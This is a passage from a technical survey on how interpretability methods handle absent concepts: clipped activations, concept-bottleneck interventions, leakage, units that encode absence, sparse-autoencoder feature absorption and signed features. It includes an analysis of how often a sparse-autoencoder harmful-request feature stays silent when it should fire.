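Shi and colleagues argue most explicitly for explaining predictions only by the concepts that are present. Their model computes concept activations for both an image and a text, such as a class name, and multiplies them concept by concept. Besides the ambiguity of negative activations, they give two reasons for setting them to zero. In a vocabulary of thousands of concepts, many small activations dilute the important ones. Also, two negative activations have a positive product, which can make an image and a text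 appear to match.

Clipping makes the activations far sparser. To measure sparsity, Shi and colleagues scale each list of activations to Euclidean length 1 and add up the absolute values. If $k$ concepts are equally active and the rest are zero, this sum is $\sqrt{k}$, so squaring it gives an equivalent number of active concepts.

| Treatment of activations | Image: sum, equivalent number | Text: sum, equivalent number |
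|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0, about 3,970 | 60.7, about 3,680 |
| Squaring | 58.8, about 3,460 | 23.5, about 550 |
| Sigmoid | 11.7, about 137 | 11.7, about 137 |
| Clipping at zero | 2.7, about 7 | 5.7, about 32 |

This is a strong practical argument, because nobody can read an explanation spread over thousands of concepts. The objection to double negatives is also partly right. A photograph of a couch and the label "parrot" might both have negative activations for "steering wheel", and that agreement is worthless. But the photograph and the label "living room" could both have negative activations for "outdoors", and that agreement is what separates a living room from a patio. The two cases differ in whether anyone would have expected the concept. Judging that requires information such as a base rate or a foil, because the sign of the product doesn't show it.

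The argument for including absent concepts in an explanation is that they can distinguish between similar alternatives. Flu shares its listed symptoms with pneumonia, so those symptoms alone can't separate the two. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe two tall, long-haired men, only one of whom wears glasses, so identifying the other requires mentioning that he doesn't wear them. Under the rules given to FLUENT, a bumble bee must lack dense hair on its hind legs. ImageNet classifiers also appear to use absences, since some of their units respond when a concept is missing.

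A presence-only model can often get these cases right, because absences still affect its scores. Shi and colleagues' formula, for example, divides the summed products by the Euclidean lengths of both lists. In a simple case where every relevant symptom has an activation of 1, flu has a cough and a fever, pneumonia has those two plus sputum and chills, and the patient has only a cough and a fever. Flu then scores $2/(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2) = 1$ and pneumonia scores $2/(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt4) = 0.71$, before a scaling factor common to both. Pneumonia scores lower because the patient lacks two of its four symptoms.

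The explanation, however, would list cough and fever at 0.5 each for flu and 0.35 each for pneumonia. It would omit sputum and chills, which determine which disease is predicted. A reader might conclude that a cough is more typical of flu, even though its activation is the same for both diseases. Clipping therefore does less harm to accuracy than to the ability to explain why the model did not predict pneumonia.

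A reasonable compromise is to keep the activations sparse but allow a few negations in the explanation. It could include a negation only if the concept would favour the foil, its absence contributes a lot relative to the base rate, and the input provides evidence that it is absent. The third condition is the hardest to meet because it requires a model that separates negated from unknown concepts.

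### What user studies have measured

Whether people benefit from being shown which concepts are absent is still mostly an open question. Shi and colleagues showed participants the five concepts that contributed most to each of 100 ImageNet predictions. Participants judged the explanations from their adapted model more informative than those from an earlier method, SpLiCE, in 66.6% of cases. But both methods use only non-negative concept values, so participants compared explanations that showed only present concepts. Mirhaji and colleagues have not yet run a user study of FLUENT.

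The most relevant evidence comes from two experiments, with 705 participants in total, reported by Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* Participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or photographs of sparrows as one of two species. Some also saw the model's six concepts in boxes, which were blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't. Three concepts indicated one class and three the other, so a grey box could be as informative as a blue one.

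| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy over seeing the label alone in either experiment. It did help with emails the model had misclassified, where participants who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. The grey boxes may have contributed to this improvement, but no group saw the blue boxes alone, so the experiments can't separate the effect of showing absences from that of showing concepts at all.

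Bogani and colleagues also removed the ambiguity from the bird photographs. CUB's labels are assigned by species, regardless of what is visible in each photograph, so they selected pictures in which all six features were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. A correct grey box therefore meant that the feature was absent. In ordinary use, it could also mean that the feature was out of view, and participants would have had no way to tell which.

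A more direct experiment would show all participants the same predictions and vary only whether the display lists detected concepts alone, detected and undetected concepts, or both with a third mark for "cannot tell". Some photographs would need to have hidden features, because a display that presents unknown concepts as absent could make people more confident when the model has the least evidence.

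## Intervening: declaring a concept absent or withdrawing it

A person who overrides the activation for "outdoors" may be adding information by declaring the concept absent, as in the photograph of the walled room, or removing information by withdrawing the concept so that the model stops relying on a guess, as in the close-up of the cushions. Setting the activation to zero is suitable only for declaring the concept absent, and only on scales where zero means absent.

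### Choosing a value for "absent"

On a probability scale, declaring a concept absent means setting its value to 0. An independently trained label predictor received exactly 0 for every absent concept during training. A predictor trained sequentially or jointly received the encoder's outputs, perhaps 0.03 or 0.1, so an exact 0 lies at the edge of its training data. This probably helps explain why Koh and colleagues and Shin and colleagues both found interventions most effective after independent training.

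A logit of 0 means even odds, and no finite logit means certain absence. In their sequential and joint bird models, which pass logits to the label predictor, Koh and colleagues therefore declared a concept absent by setting its logit to the 5th percentile of its training-set values, and present by setting it to the 95th. They call this choice ad hoc. When they connected a joint model's predictor to probabilities instead, interventions worked better, but the error before any intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

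A fixed percentile does not account for how common the concept is. If 97% of the training photographs show it, the photograph at the 5th percentile probably shows it too, so a user who declares the concept absent enters a value typical of photographs that show it. Rare concepts have the same problem at the 95th percentile. Koh and colleagues kept CUB concepts found in as few as ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. For the rarest of these, the 95th percentile falls at the boundary between birds with the feature and birds without it.

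Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that the procedure breaks Bayes' rule. The scores to expect from an absent concept depend on how scores are distributed in the data, and inverting the sigmoid leaves that distribution out. A simple repair is to use the median logit of the training images in which the concept is labelled absent. Their own model, the minimal CBM, fixes the values in advance. Training pulls a concept's score towards −3 when the concept is absent and towards 3 when it is present, and interventions use the same targets. (A concept embedding model needs only a probability of 0, which selects its absence vector.)

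Setting a concept to its true value can make the species prediction worse. Most Black Terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones, and majority voting marks them all as black. Shin and colleagues found that intervening reduced the error for these minority birds only when it set the underparts to black. A user who truthfully declares "black underparts" absent could therefore change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

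### Three ways to withdraw a concept

Knab and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues to show that a zero is ambiguous, but Shin and colleagues' experiment tested only the practice of writing 0 for concepts an annotator could not judge. It did not involve weak evidence or compare other ways of withdrawing a concept. Shin and colleagues advise against intervening on hidden concepts at all, so the encoder's prediction stays in place.

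Three better replacements for the guess are the concept's base rate, an average over both possible values, and an "unknown" input that the label predictor has learned to use. We can compare them using the scoring function from the previous section, $0.5 + 2\cdot\text{couch} - 3\cdot\text{outdoors}$. A photograph with a couch scores 2.5 for "living room" if "outdoors" is absent and −0.5 if it is present. The sigmoid turns these scores into probabilities of 0.92 and 0.38. Suppose the base rate of "outdoors" is 0.4.

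| Intervention on "outdoors" | Calculation | Probability of "living room" |
|---|---|---|
| Declare it absent | $\sigma(2.5)$ | 0.92 |
| Declare it present | $\sigma(-0.5)$ | 0.38 |
| Withdraw it by substituting the base rate | $\sigma(2.5 - 3\times0.4) = \sigma(1.3)$ | 0.79 |
| Withdraw it by averaging the outputs | $0.6\times0.92 + 0.4\times0.38$ | 0.71 |

Writing 0 for a concept the user can't judge would thus overstate the probability of a living room by about 0.2. The two ways of withdrawing the concept give different results because the sigmoid is curved. Averaging applies the sigmoid to the score for each possibility and then averages the probabilities, while substitution averages the scores before applying the sigmoid. From a score of 1.3, learning that the couch is indoors would raise the probability by only 0.14, while learning that it is outdoors would lower it by 0.41.

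Averaging follows from the rules of probability. If $k$ stands for the concepts whose values are known, then

$$P(y\mid k) = \sum_{v\in\{0,1\}} P(c=v\mid k)\,P(y\mid c=v,\,k).$$

Averaging is exact if the label predictor is calibrated for definite concept values and the averaging weights are right. Substitution treats the photograph as 40% outdoors, but an independently trained predictor had no such photographs in its training data. This matters more when the concept's weight in the predictor is larger in magnitude. With a weight of −10 instead of −3, averaging gives 0.55 and substitution gives 0.18, so the two methods predict different labels.

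Averaging takes more computation. A linear layer can quickly evaluate the 1,024 combinations of values for ten withdrawn concepts, but fifty concepts have about a quadrillion. Random sampling avoids evaluating every combination. Shin and colleagues tested drawing five sets of zeros and ones according to the encoder's probabilities, predicting the label from each set, and averaging the predictions. To withdraw a concept, a builder can use the same method but draw that concept's value according to its base rate.

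A label predictor trained with a mask for unknown concepts needs no averaging when used, because it has learned the effect of missing information from examples with randomly hidden values. To match the averaged probability, marking "outdoors" as unknown instead of absent has to lower the score by 1.63 in a photograph with a couch, but by only 0.89 in one without. A linear predictor can only approximate these reductions because a single weight can't produce both, but a small nonlinear network could.

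### When concepts depend on one another

The base rate of 0.4 is for all photographs, but this one has a couch. If only 10% of the photographs with a couch were taken outdoors, the right weight is 0.1. Averaging then gives 0.87 and substitution gives 0.90, so the earlier figures of 0.71 and 0.79 were both too low.

On CUB the error could be far larger, because every bird of a species has the same concept labels. If a bird's other features already identify it as a Black Tern, black wings are almost certain. Entering a base rate of, say, 20% for black wings would then count as evidence against the correct species. Withdrawing a concept this way would probably cause some of the same damage that Shin and colleagues measured with zeros.

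Dependence between concepts also causes errors when a user withdraws them. Suppose a model has separate concepts for "indoors" and "outdoors", with base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and exactly one of them is always present. If a user withdraws both, averaging over them as if they were independent gives a weight of 0.24 to photographs that are both and 0.24 to photographs that are neither, so nearly half of the average comes from impossible cases. If a user withdraws only "black wings" while the activations for brown, grey and white wings stay near zero, those zeros still imply that the wings are black, so the user has to withdraw the whole group. Koh and colleagues already correct concepts in groups, assuming that a person who looks at the wing reports its colour once instead of answering a yes-or-no question about every colour.

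A builder can estimate the missing probability from the training labels, for example with a logistic regression that predicts the withdrawn concept from the others. Knab and colleagues describe two newer CBMs that contain something similar. One learns to update further concepts after a correction, and the other explicitly models the correlations between concepts. They still consider it an open question how interventions should spread to other concepts.

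### What an exact zero deletes

Declaring a concept absent can change the predicted label even when the encoder had already predicted its absence. Activations of 0.03 and 0.05 both count as "absent", but the encoder may give 0.03 to most living rooms and 0.05 to most bedrooms. This is concept leakage. Replacing both activations with 0 removes the difference, which the label predictor may have been using to tell the rooms apart.

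Changing a concept's probability from 0.03 to 0.05 can have a large effect if the predictor works on logits. The logits are −3.48 and −2.94, and with a weight of 4, the gap of 0.53 changes the odds on a label by a factor of about 8. If the predictor uses probabilities instead, the same weight changes the odds by a factor of only 1.08, although training can make the weight larger. Averaging the outputs of a predictor that receives only zeros and ones limits the effect further, to a shift of at most two percentage points in the label's probability.

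Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, isolated the problem with artificial data in which every concept is absent from every example, so the concepts contain no information about the label. A label predictor that received the encoder's probabilities was still right 98% of the time. Rounding those probabilities to 0 or 1 reduced its accuracy to 47%, about what guessing gives. The encoder had learned to put all the examples on the "absent" side of its decision boundary, but their distances from the boundary still revealed the label. The predictor compared each example with its three nearest neighbours, which can exploit tiny differences, so the experiment measured what information the activations contain, not what a typical linear layer would use.

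Rounding also discards real uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues address this by running the encoder many times with random neurons switched off, rounding each output, and averaging the rounded values. An activation of 0.3 then means that 30% of the runs detected the concept. On the data without concepts, accuracy stayed near chance. On another artificial dataset, where the concept was impossible to determine for examples in one class, accuracy rose from 52% with plain rounding to 95%.

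Leakage may also explain why some interventions make predictions worse. On SkinCon, a collection of skin photographs labelled with clinical concepts, Shin and colleagues found that correcting concepts raised the error of sequentially and jointly trained models, whichever concepts they corrected. They suspect that the concept list was too short and that the models had relied on information that the corrections erased.

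### Removing leakage or tolerating it

Almudévar and colleagues want to remove leakage, and argue that ordinary training rewards an activation for containing a concept but never penalises it for containing anything else. The minimal CBM adds that penalty, which is the squared distance between a concept's score and its target of −3 or 3. It also adds random noise to the scores during training, which blurs small differences between two absent concepts.

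Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by how much the activations reduced uncertainty about properties missing from the concept list, beyond the reduction from the true concepts. On MPI3D, a set of images of simple objects, the reduction was 28.1% for an ordinary CBM and zero for the strictest minimal CBM. Accuracy also fell, from 99.9% to 24.9% on MPI3D, where the concepts hardly determine the label, and from 77.6% to 73.5% on CUB. They don't consider such losses a defect, because the lost accuracy had come from information the concepts didn't name. On three datasets with informative concepts, they found that correcting many concepts could raise an ordinary CBM's error, and that minimal CBMs with a mild or medium penalty generally gained most from interventions.

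Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is benign if an unnamed part of the representation holds what the concept list lacks, while the information about each named concept stays in the part that an intervention replaces. To encourage this, training adds a second label error, computed with every concept set to its true value. On CUB with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed activations reached 73.3% accuracy when trained this way, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM. It predicted the concepts about as well as the CBM and still improved with interventions. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted activations for each species were also among the CBM's top five.

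In a model like this, declaring "outdoors" absent deletes nothing else that the predictor needs. Withdrawing it is harder, because the unnamed activations may also encode the sky and the grass. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a side channel of this kind prevents clean interventions on a single concept. Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage rules out such duplication, but the proposed training discourages it only indirectly. The added error also uses only definite concept values, so training includes no withdrawn concepts. Builders who want to let users answer "cannot tell" therefore have a stronger reason to remove leakage than those who only let users correct mistakes.

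### People who are unsure

Most intervention experiments assume that the person intervening always knows the answer. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* dropped that assumption and let people enter probabilities. The researchers first simulated uncertainty, then used the certainty marks in CUB. Those marks are words such as "probably", which someone has to convert to numbers, and the choice of numbers sometimes greatly changed the accuracy after interventions.

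A worker may be certain that a beak isn't rounded but unsure whether it is dagger-like or pointed. The appropriate values might be 0% for rounded, 70% for dagger-like and 30% for pointed, which combine a negated concept with two uncertain ones. Spreading the doubt over all the shapes makes the worker appear unsure about "rounded" too, and interventions that did this worked substantially worse.

To get more detailed answers, the researchers recruited 89 crowd workers. Each saw two bird photographs and gave probabilities for all 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour, which produced 4,984 annotations. About half of the photographs were ones that the tested models had misclassified. Workers selected the values they found plausible and dragged a bar to set a probability for each. Values they didn't select counted as 0%. They seldom selected "buff", even for birds that were buff, so a zero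 could mean that they had ruled a colour out or hadn't thought of it. They tended to set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, although most were reasonably well calibrated.

When the models received these answers, some interventions corrected a wrong label and others made a correct one wrong. Training on uncertain concept labels reduced the harm, but in simulations too much uncertainty in training made the models worse. The experiments used the substitution method, entering people's probabilities directly as activations, and this may have caused part of the harm. The study's test on chest X-rays also coded uncertain findings as 0.5 and unknown ones as 0, the same value it used for findings that a radiologist had ruled out.

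Bogani and colleagues ran the newest experiments on how people intervene, using emails and sparrows. Their interface let one group switch each concept between "detected" and "not detected".

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong concepts that participants changed | 22% | 33% |
| Share of correct concepts that participants changed | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items with at least one change | 82% | 88% |
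| Accuracy on items without a change | 83% | 79% |
| Participants who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |

Participants were better at finding errors in the birds' visible features than in email concepts such as time pressure, which are partly a matter of judgement. A participant who was unsure could only accept the model's value or switch to the opposite one. A "cannot tell" option might therefore help most with the emails. Accuracy was higher on sparrows where participants changed a value, but this doesn't prove that the changes helped, because participants chose when to intervene.

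Bogani and colleagues also criticise an earlier card-game experiment in which people had to use continuous sliders to adjust yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the dealer's card was worth ten. Values in the middle may have been hard to interpret. The crowd workers' bars were clearer because they stood for probabilities, but filling them in for 28 groups per photograph is slow.

### An interface with three answers

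An interface that offers "present", "absent" and "cannot tell" could work as follows.

1. Each concept keeps the model's own activation until the user chooses an answer, and the user can return to that activation later. An untouched concept never counts as "absent" or "cannot tell".
2. Concepts that exclude one another, such as wing colours, appear as a group. The user can rule out some colours and stay unsure about the rest. The program gives the excluded colours a probability of 0 and divides the remainder among the others according to how common they are in similar training examples.
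3. For "present" and "absent", the program enters 1 and 0 if the label predictor takes probabilities. If it takes logits, the program enters the median logit of the training images with or without the concept.
4. For "cannot tell", the program uses the predictor's "unknown" input if training included one. Otherwise it averages the label probabilities over the possible values, weighted by how likely each value is given the other concepts. It falls back on the base rate only if it has no estimate of that kind.
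5. The screen shows the separate results next to the average, for example "living room: 92% if indoors, 38% if outdoors". If the label is the same in both cases, the user can move on. If it isn't, they know that a wider photograph would be worth finding.
6. The program saves the answer itself along with the number it entered. A stored 0.4 could be a base rate, an encoder's output or a person's estimate, whereas a stored "cannot tell" can later serve as a training label for hidden concepts.

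## Finding absence in networks without labelled concepts

The methods described so far need a model with a named activation for each concept. Most neural networks have no named activations, so researchers look for concepts after training, usually by checking which inputs activate a unit and naming the unit after what those inputs share. Such a name can omit part of what the unit does, because some units respond to the absence of a concept.

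### Units that respond to a missing concept

*What is Missing?* defines this behaviour, which it calls encoded absence, by an intervention on the input. Let $C$ be 1 if a concept is in the photograph $x$ and 0 if it isn't, and let $z$ be a unit's activation. The unit encodes the concept's absence in that photograph if

$$z(x, C=1) < z(x, C=0).$$

Such a unit needs a negative weight and a source of positive activation. Suppose an earlier layer has one unit for "couch" and one for "outdoors", each with an activation of 1 when its concept is present. A later unit can then compute $\operatorname{ReLU}(\text{couch} - \text{outdoors})$. With the negative weight alone, this unit would never be active, so something must raise its activation above zero when "outdoors" is absent. The "couch" unit does this here, but a constant offset or an average over the previous layer would also work.

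| Photograph | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Couch in a walled room | 1 | 1 |
| Couch on a patio | 0 | 0 |
| Walled room without a couch | 0 | 0 |
| Garden without a couch | −1 | 0 |

The later unit outputs 0 for three very different photographs, and its output of 1 is ambiguous too. In the close-up of the cushions, the "outdoors" unit has nothing to respond to and outputs 0, so the later unit outputs 1, as it does for the walled room. A unit of this kind gives the same output whether a concept is absent or out of view.

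*What is Missing?* describes a similar case as an advantage. A classifier can recognise a Border Collie with a partly hidden snout more confidently if it detects no features of a Leonberger, another dog breed. That is reasonable if the rest of the dog is visible, but a hidden snout would show no Leonberger features even if the dog were a Leonberger.

### Why standard explanations miss it, and two remedies

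Attribution methods divide a unit's activation among the parts of the input. As with linear label predictors, an absent concept contributes nothing, so the explanation for the walled room lists only the couch. Activation maximisation searches for the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. Those inputs contain a couch and nothing from the outdoors, so a researcher would probably name the unit "couch".

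*What is Missing?* proposes two remedies. The first is to compute the attribution for a class on images of other classes. On the patio photograph, this shows that "outdoors" contributes −1. The second is to search for inputs that minimise the activation. This search has to use the value before the ReLU, because many inputs have an activation of exactly zero after it. Neither algorithm is new, but earlier work had treated minimisation as a technical variant and had not used it to find absences.

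The researchers checked both remedies on a small network trained to tell whether an image of scattered red and blue pixels also contained a green one. The output for "no green pixel" had learned a positive weight for red and blue and a negative weight for green. On images without green, standard attribution highlighted only the other pixels. On images with green, it gave the green pixel a negative value, which revealed that the output depended on the absence of green.

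### Measuring the effect with patches

The researchers looked for encoded absences in real image classifiers. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each, and measured the unit's average activation again.

| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
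| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The random patch shows how much activation falls just because a patch covers part of the photograph and has unnatural edges. The much larger drop with the least-activating patch must come from its content. An older method, which describes units with logical expressions such as "dog and not water", did not find content that had this effect. In VGG19, patches showing its "not" concepts lowered average activation to 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same units. The method looks for concepts that don't overlap with a unit's active regions, but these concepts may not suppress the unit.

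Least-activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 units tested in VGG19 and on 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. These counts are less surprising given that the definition includes any drop, however small, and that the researchers had selected the patches for producing low activations. A "concept" in the paper can also be any family of patterns with a common effect, whether or not a person could name it. The counts are therefore evidence that suppression is nearly universal in these layers, but not that nearly every unit encodes the absence of something a person could name. The paper illustrates three cases in which a unit combines features of one animal with the absence of a similar animal's features. In these cases, the researchers picked three of eight patches by hand to make the pattern clearer.

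Suppression also affects the predicted label, though less than one might expect from the activations. The researchers found the most important unit for each correctly classified photograph and pasted its eight least-activating patches along the border. The label changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When the researchers prevented any unit's activation from rising, the label changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Most of the original effect therefore came from the evidence the patches added. The test used only one unit per photograph, so it probably understates the total effect of suppression.

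### A skin classifier that relied on a missing patch

Encoded absence can also hide a bias. In ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, benign lesions often appear next to colourful patches, and a classifier can learn to rely on the patch instead of the lesion. The researchers exaggerated this bias by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones.

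A known remedy penalises the network when the patch contributes to the score for the correct label. *What is Missing?* adds the same penalty for the other label. If $A(x,t)$ is the attribution for the correct label $t$, $t'$ is the other label and $P(x)$ marks the pixels of the patch, the full penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{|A(x,t)\,P(x)| + |A(x,t')\,P(x)|}{|P(x)|},$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The first term discourages the network from reasoning "benign, because there is a patch". Without the other term, it can still reason "malignant, because there is no patch". The table gives the average accuracy on benign and malignant lesions.

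| Training | Patches on benign lesions, as in training | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

A network trained without any patches also scores 0.81 on images without them, and the paper concludes that its method removes the bias, but the last column suggests that some remains. The network trained with both penalties recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one, so a patch still made it more likely to classify a malignant lesion as benign. The gain from the second penalty also varied. The penalty raised accuracy on the inverted test from 0.46 to 0.64 when only half of the training images had the bias, but only from 0.56 to 0.60 in a vision transformer, a different type of network.

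The paper lists several limits. Computing attributions for other classes roughly doubled the computation in the skin experiment, and the extra computation grows with the number of classes. A negative attribution can be noise. The definition also assumes that a concept can be added or removed while everything else stays the same, but removing an object from a photograph means filling the gap with something. All the experiments used image classifiers, and they mostly treated each unit as a separate concept direction. If a network's activation function allows strong negative values, a unit could signal a concept's presence with a negative value, and minimising the unit's activation would then reveal the concept it detects.

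### Why a sparse feature can be silent

Units in large language models often respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

$$u = W^\top x + b_e, \qquad z = \phi(u), \qquad \hat x = Dz + b.$$

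The encoder gives each feature a score $u_i$, the function $\phi$ sets most of the scores to zero, and the decoder reconstructs $x$ from the rest. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts that activate it. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) compares the usual choices of $\phi$ and adds one that keeps the scores furthest from zero, whatever their sign. The table applies four choices of $\phi$ to the made-up scores 2.1, 0.9, 0.4, −0.1 and −1.8.

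| Rule | Feature activations |
|---|---|
| ReLU: remove negative scores | 2.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU: remove scores below 0.5 | 2.1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK: keep the highest score | 2.1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| AbsTopK: keep the two scores furthest from zero | 2.1, 0, 0, 0, −1.8 |

The third feature is zero under JumpReLU because its score is below the threshold, which may mean that the text supports the concept only weakly. The second feature is zero under TopK because another feature has a higher score. The same score of 0.9 would be kept in a text where it was the highest, so a zero under TopK depends on what else the text contains. Anyone who runs the autoencoder can distinguish these cases by printing $u_i$ beside $z_i$.

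### When a more specific feature takes over

A feature can also be inactive when its concept is present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letters of words in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One feature was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. In what the researchers call feature absorption, a feature for the word "short" was active instead. It pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active as the general feature normally was, which made up the difference. When the researchers removed that direction from the "short" feature, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

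Absorption occurs because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features. Take a general concept, "outdoors", and a specific one, "garden", which in this example only ever occurs outdoors. Let their directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular and have length 1. Chanin and colleagues consider an autoencoder whose encoder detects "outdoors" with $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and "garden" with $f_2$. Its decoder writes $f_1$ for "outdoors" and $f_2 + \delta f_1$ for "garden". For a garden, the input is $f_1 + f_2$, so the two activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

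$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1, but the activations add up to $2-\delta$, so the penalty on activity is smallest at $\delta = 1$. If 25% of inputs are outdoors and 5% show a garden, the average penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. With full absorption, the "outdoors" feature has an activation of 0 for every garden. Printing the score $u_1$ does not help, because it is also exactly 0.

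Absorption can also be partial. In a simulation where the strength of the general concept varied, its feature activated at 0.22 instead of 1 when both concepts were fully present, and did not activate at all when the general concept was a quarter weaker. A person reading the 0.22 would take it as weak evidence of the general concept, even though that concept was fully present.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. They count a case only if the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates, so they expect the true rates to be higher. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, extends the measure to partial absorption and absorption shared among several features.

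Absorption rates depend heavily on the autoencoder's design. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that Matryoshka autoencoders reduced first-letter absorption in Gemma 2 2B from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, but explained two percentage points less of the variance. These autoencoders also have to reconstruct the input using only smaller parts of the dictionary, so a specific feature can't always replace a general one. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty instead, and reports the lowest absorption among designs with high reconstruction quality. It doesn't count Matryoshka autoencoders among those designs.

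More training data does not necessarily reduce absorption. In one set of results from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the absorption score rose from 11.4% to 14.3% when the amount of randomly selected data grew tenfold. With another selection method, it rose from 16.4% to 36.5%. Much of this evidence concerns first letters, a convenient test because the right answer is always known. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts.

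### What silence from a harmful-request detector is worth

Missed detections matter most when someone uses a feature to warn of a problem. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a feature for harmful requests, where the texts that activate it do not show which harmful requests it misses. They measured missed detections for features of all kinds in a large autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, a language model read 15 texts that activated it and wrote ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

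Most features did well, but of 1,347 that were easy to interpret, 82 failed to activate on at least half of the new texts and 23 failed on at least 80%. Poor imitations don't explain these failures. When people compared texts that had failed to activate a feature with its original examples, they rated 79% of them indistinguishable, nearly the same as the 83% for real examples.

Suppose an alarm with these miss rates also goes off for 5% of harmless requests, and that 10% of all requests are harmful. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets 5% as the maximum false-alarm rate for a detector that combines many features, trained and tested on 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts. When the alarm stays off, the likelihood ratio of harmful to harmless is the miss rate divided by 0.95.

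| Miss rate | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability that a silent request is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 5.5% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 8.6% |

If a harmful-request feature were as insensitive as the worst 23 features, a zero activation would lower the probability that a request is harmful only from 10% to 8.6%. These miss rates come from interpretable features in general, so anyone who deploys a feature as an alarm has to measure how often it misses harmful requests, even if its false-alarm rate is already limited.

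Tian and colleagues excluded rarely active features, so features for rare kinds of harmful content might do worse than the ones they tested. However, a detector that combines many features can catch some of the cases that a single feature misses. For example, if a feature for a particular poison has absorbed "harmful request", the combined detector can respond to the poison feature instead.

### Signed features, and opposites that are not negations

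AbsTopK keeps negative activations because many concepts have an opposite. With the other rules, an autoencoder needs separate features for "male" and "female". Zhu and colleagues show a single AbsTopK feature that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in sentences that differ only in that word. They report that AbsTopK autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU ones at most sparsity levels. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that TopK reconstructed more accurately than AbsTopK in one language model and one vision model, and suggests that differences in training may explain the conflicting results.

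Zhu and colleagues also write that such features encode a concept's "negation or semantic opposition", but negation and opposition are different. "Woman" is an opposite of "man", while "not a man" is also true of a bridge. Ideally, this feature would be zero for a sentence about a bridge, and also for one about a person of unstated sex. A negative value therefore identifies only one way of not being a man, and zero still covers both the other ways and the unknown cases. A signed feature could work much better for "outdoors", because "indoors" means nearly the same as "not outdoors".

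A feature's positive and negative sides may not even represent opposites. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, built a signed autoencoder to represent pairs such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" with one feature. Depending on the model and the location within it, 4% to 77% of features were active often enough on both sides for the researchers to measure each side separately. But in a blinded audit, judges could rarely name an opposition between a feature's two sides. This was equally true of the older designs tested. One feature had the phrase "Parent Revolution" on one side and media outlets owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other.

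An autoencoder probably stores two unrelated concepts on one feature with opposite signs because this saves space, and it works well as long as the concepts seldom occur together. When they do, they can cancel out and produce another ambiguous zero. Wieciech and colleagues found that turning a signed feature up and down affected the model in opposite directions, so the sign matters for control, but this doesn't justify labelling the negative side as the negation of the positive concept.

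### Probes with a third answer

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Many researchers have used probes to find out whether a language model represents a statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that these probes usually place truth and falsehood at opposite ends of one line. That amounts to assuming

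$$P(\phi \mid K) = 1 - P(\neg\phi \mid K),$$

where $\phi$ is the statement and $K$ is what the model learned in training. A statement the model knows nothing about still has to land somewhere on the line, and they found that ordinary probes often classify such statements confidently as true or false.

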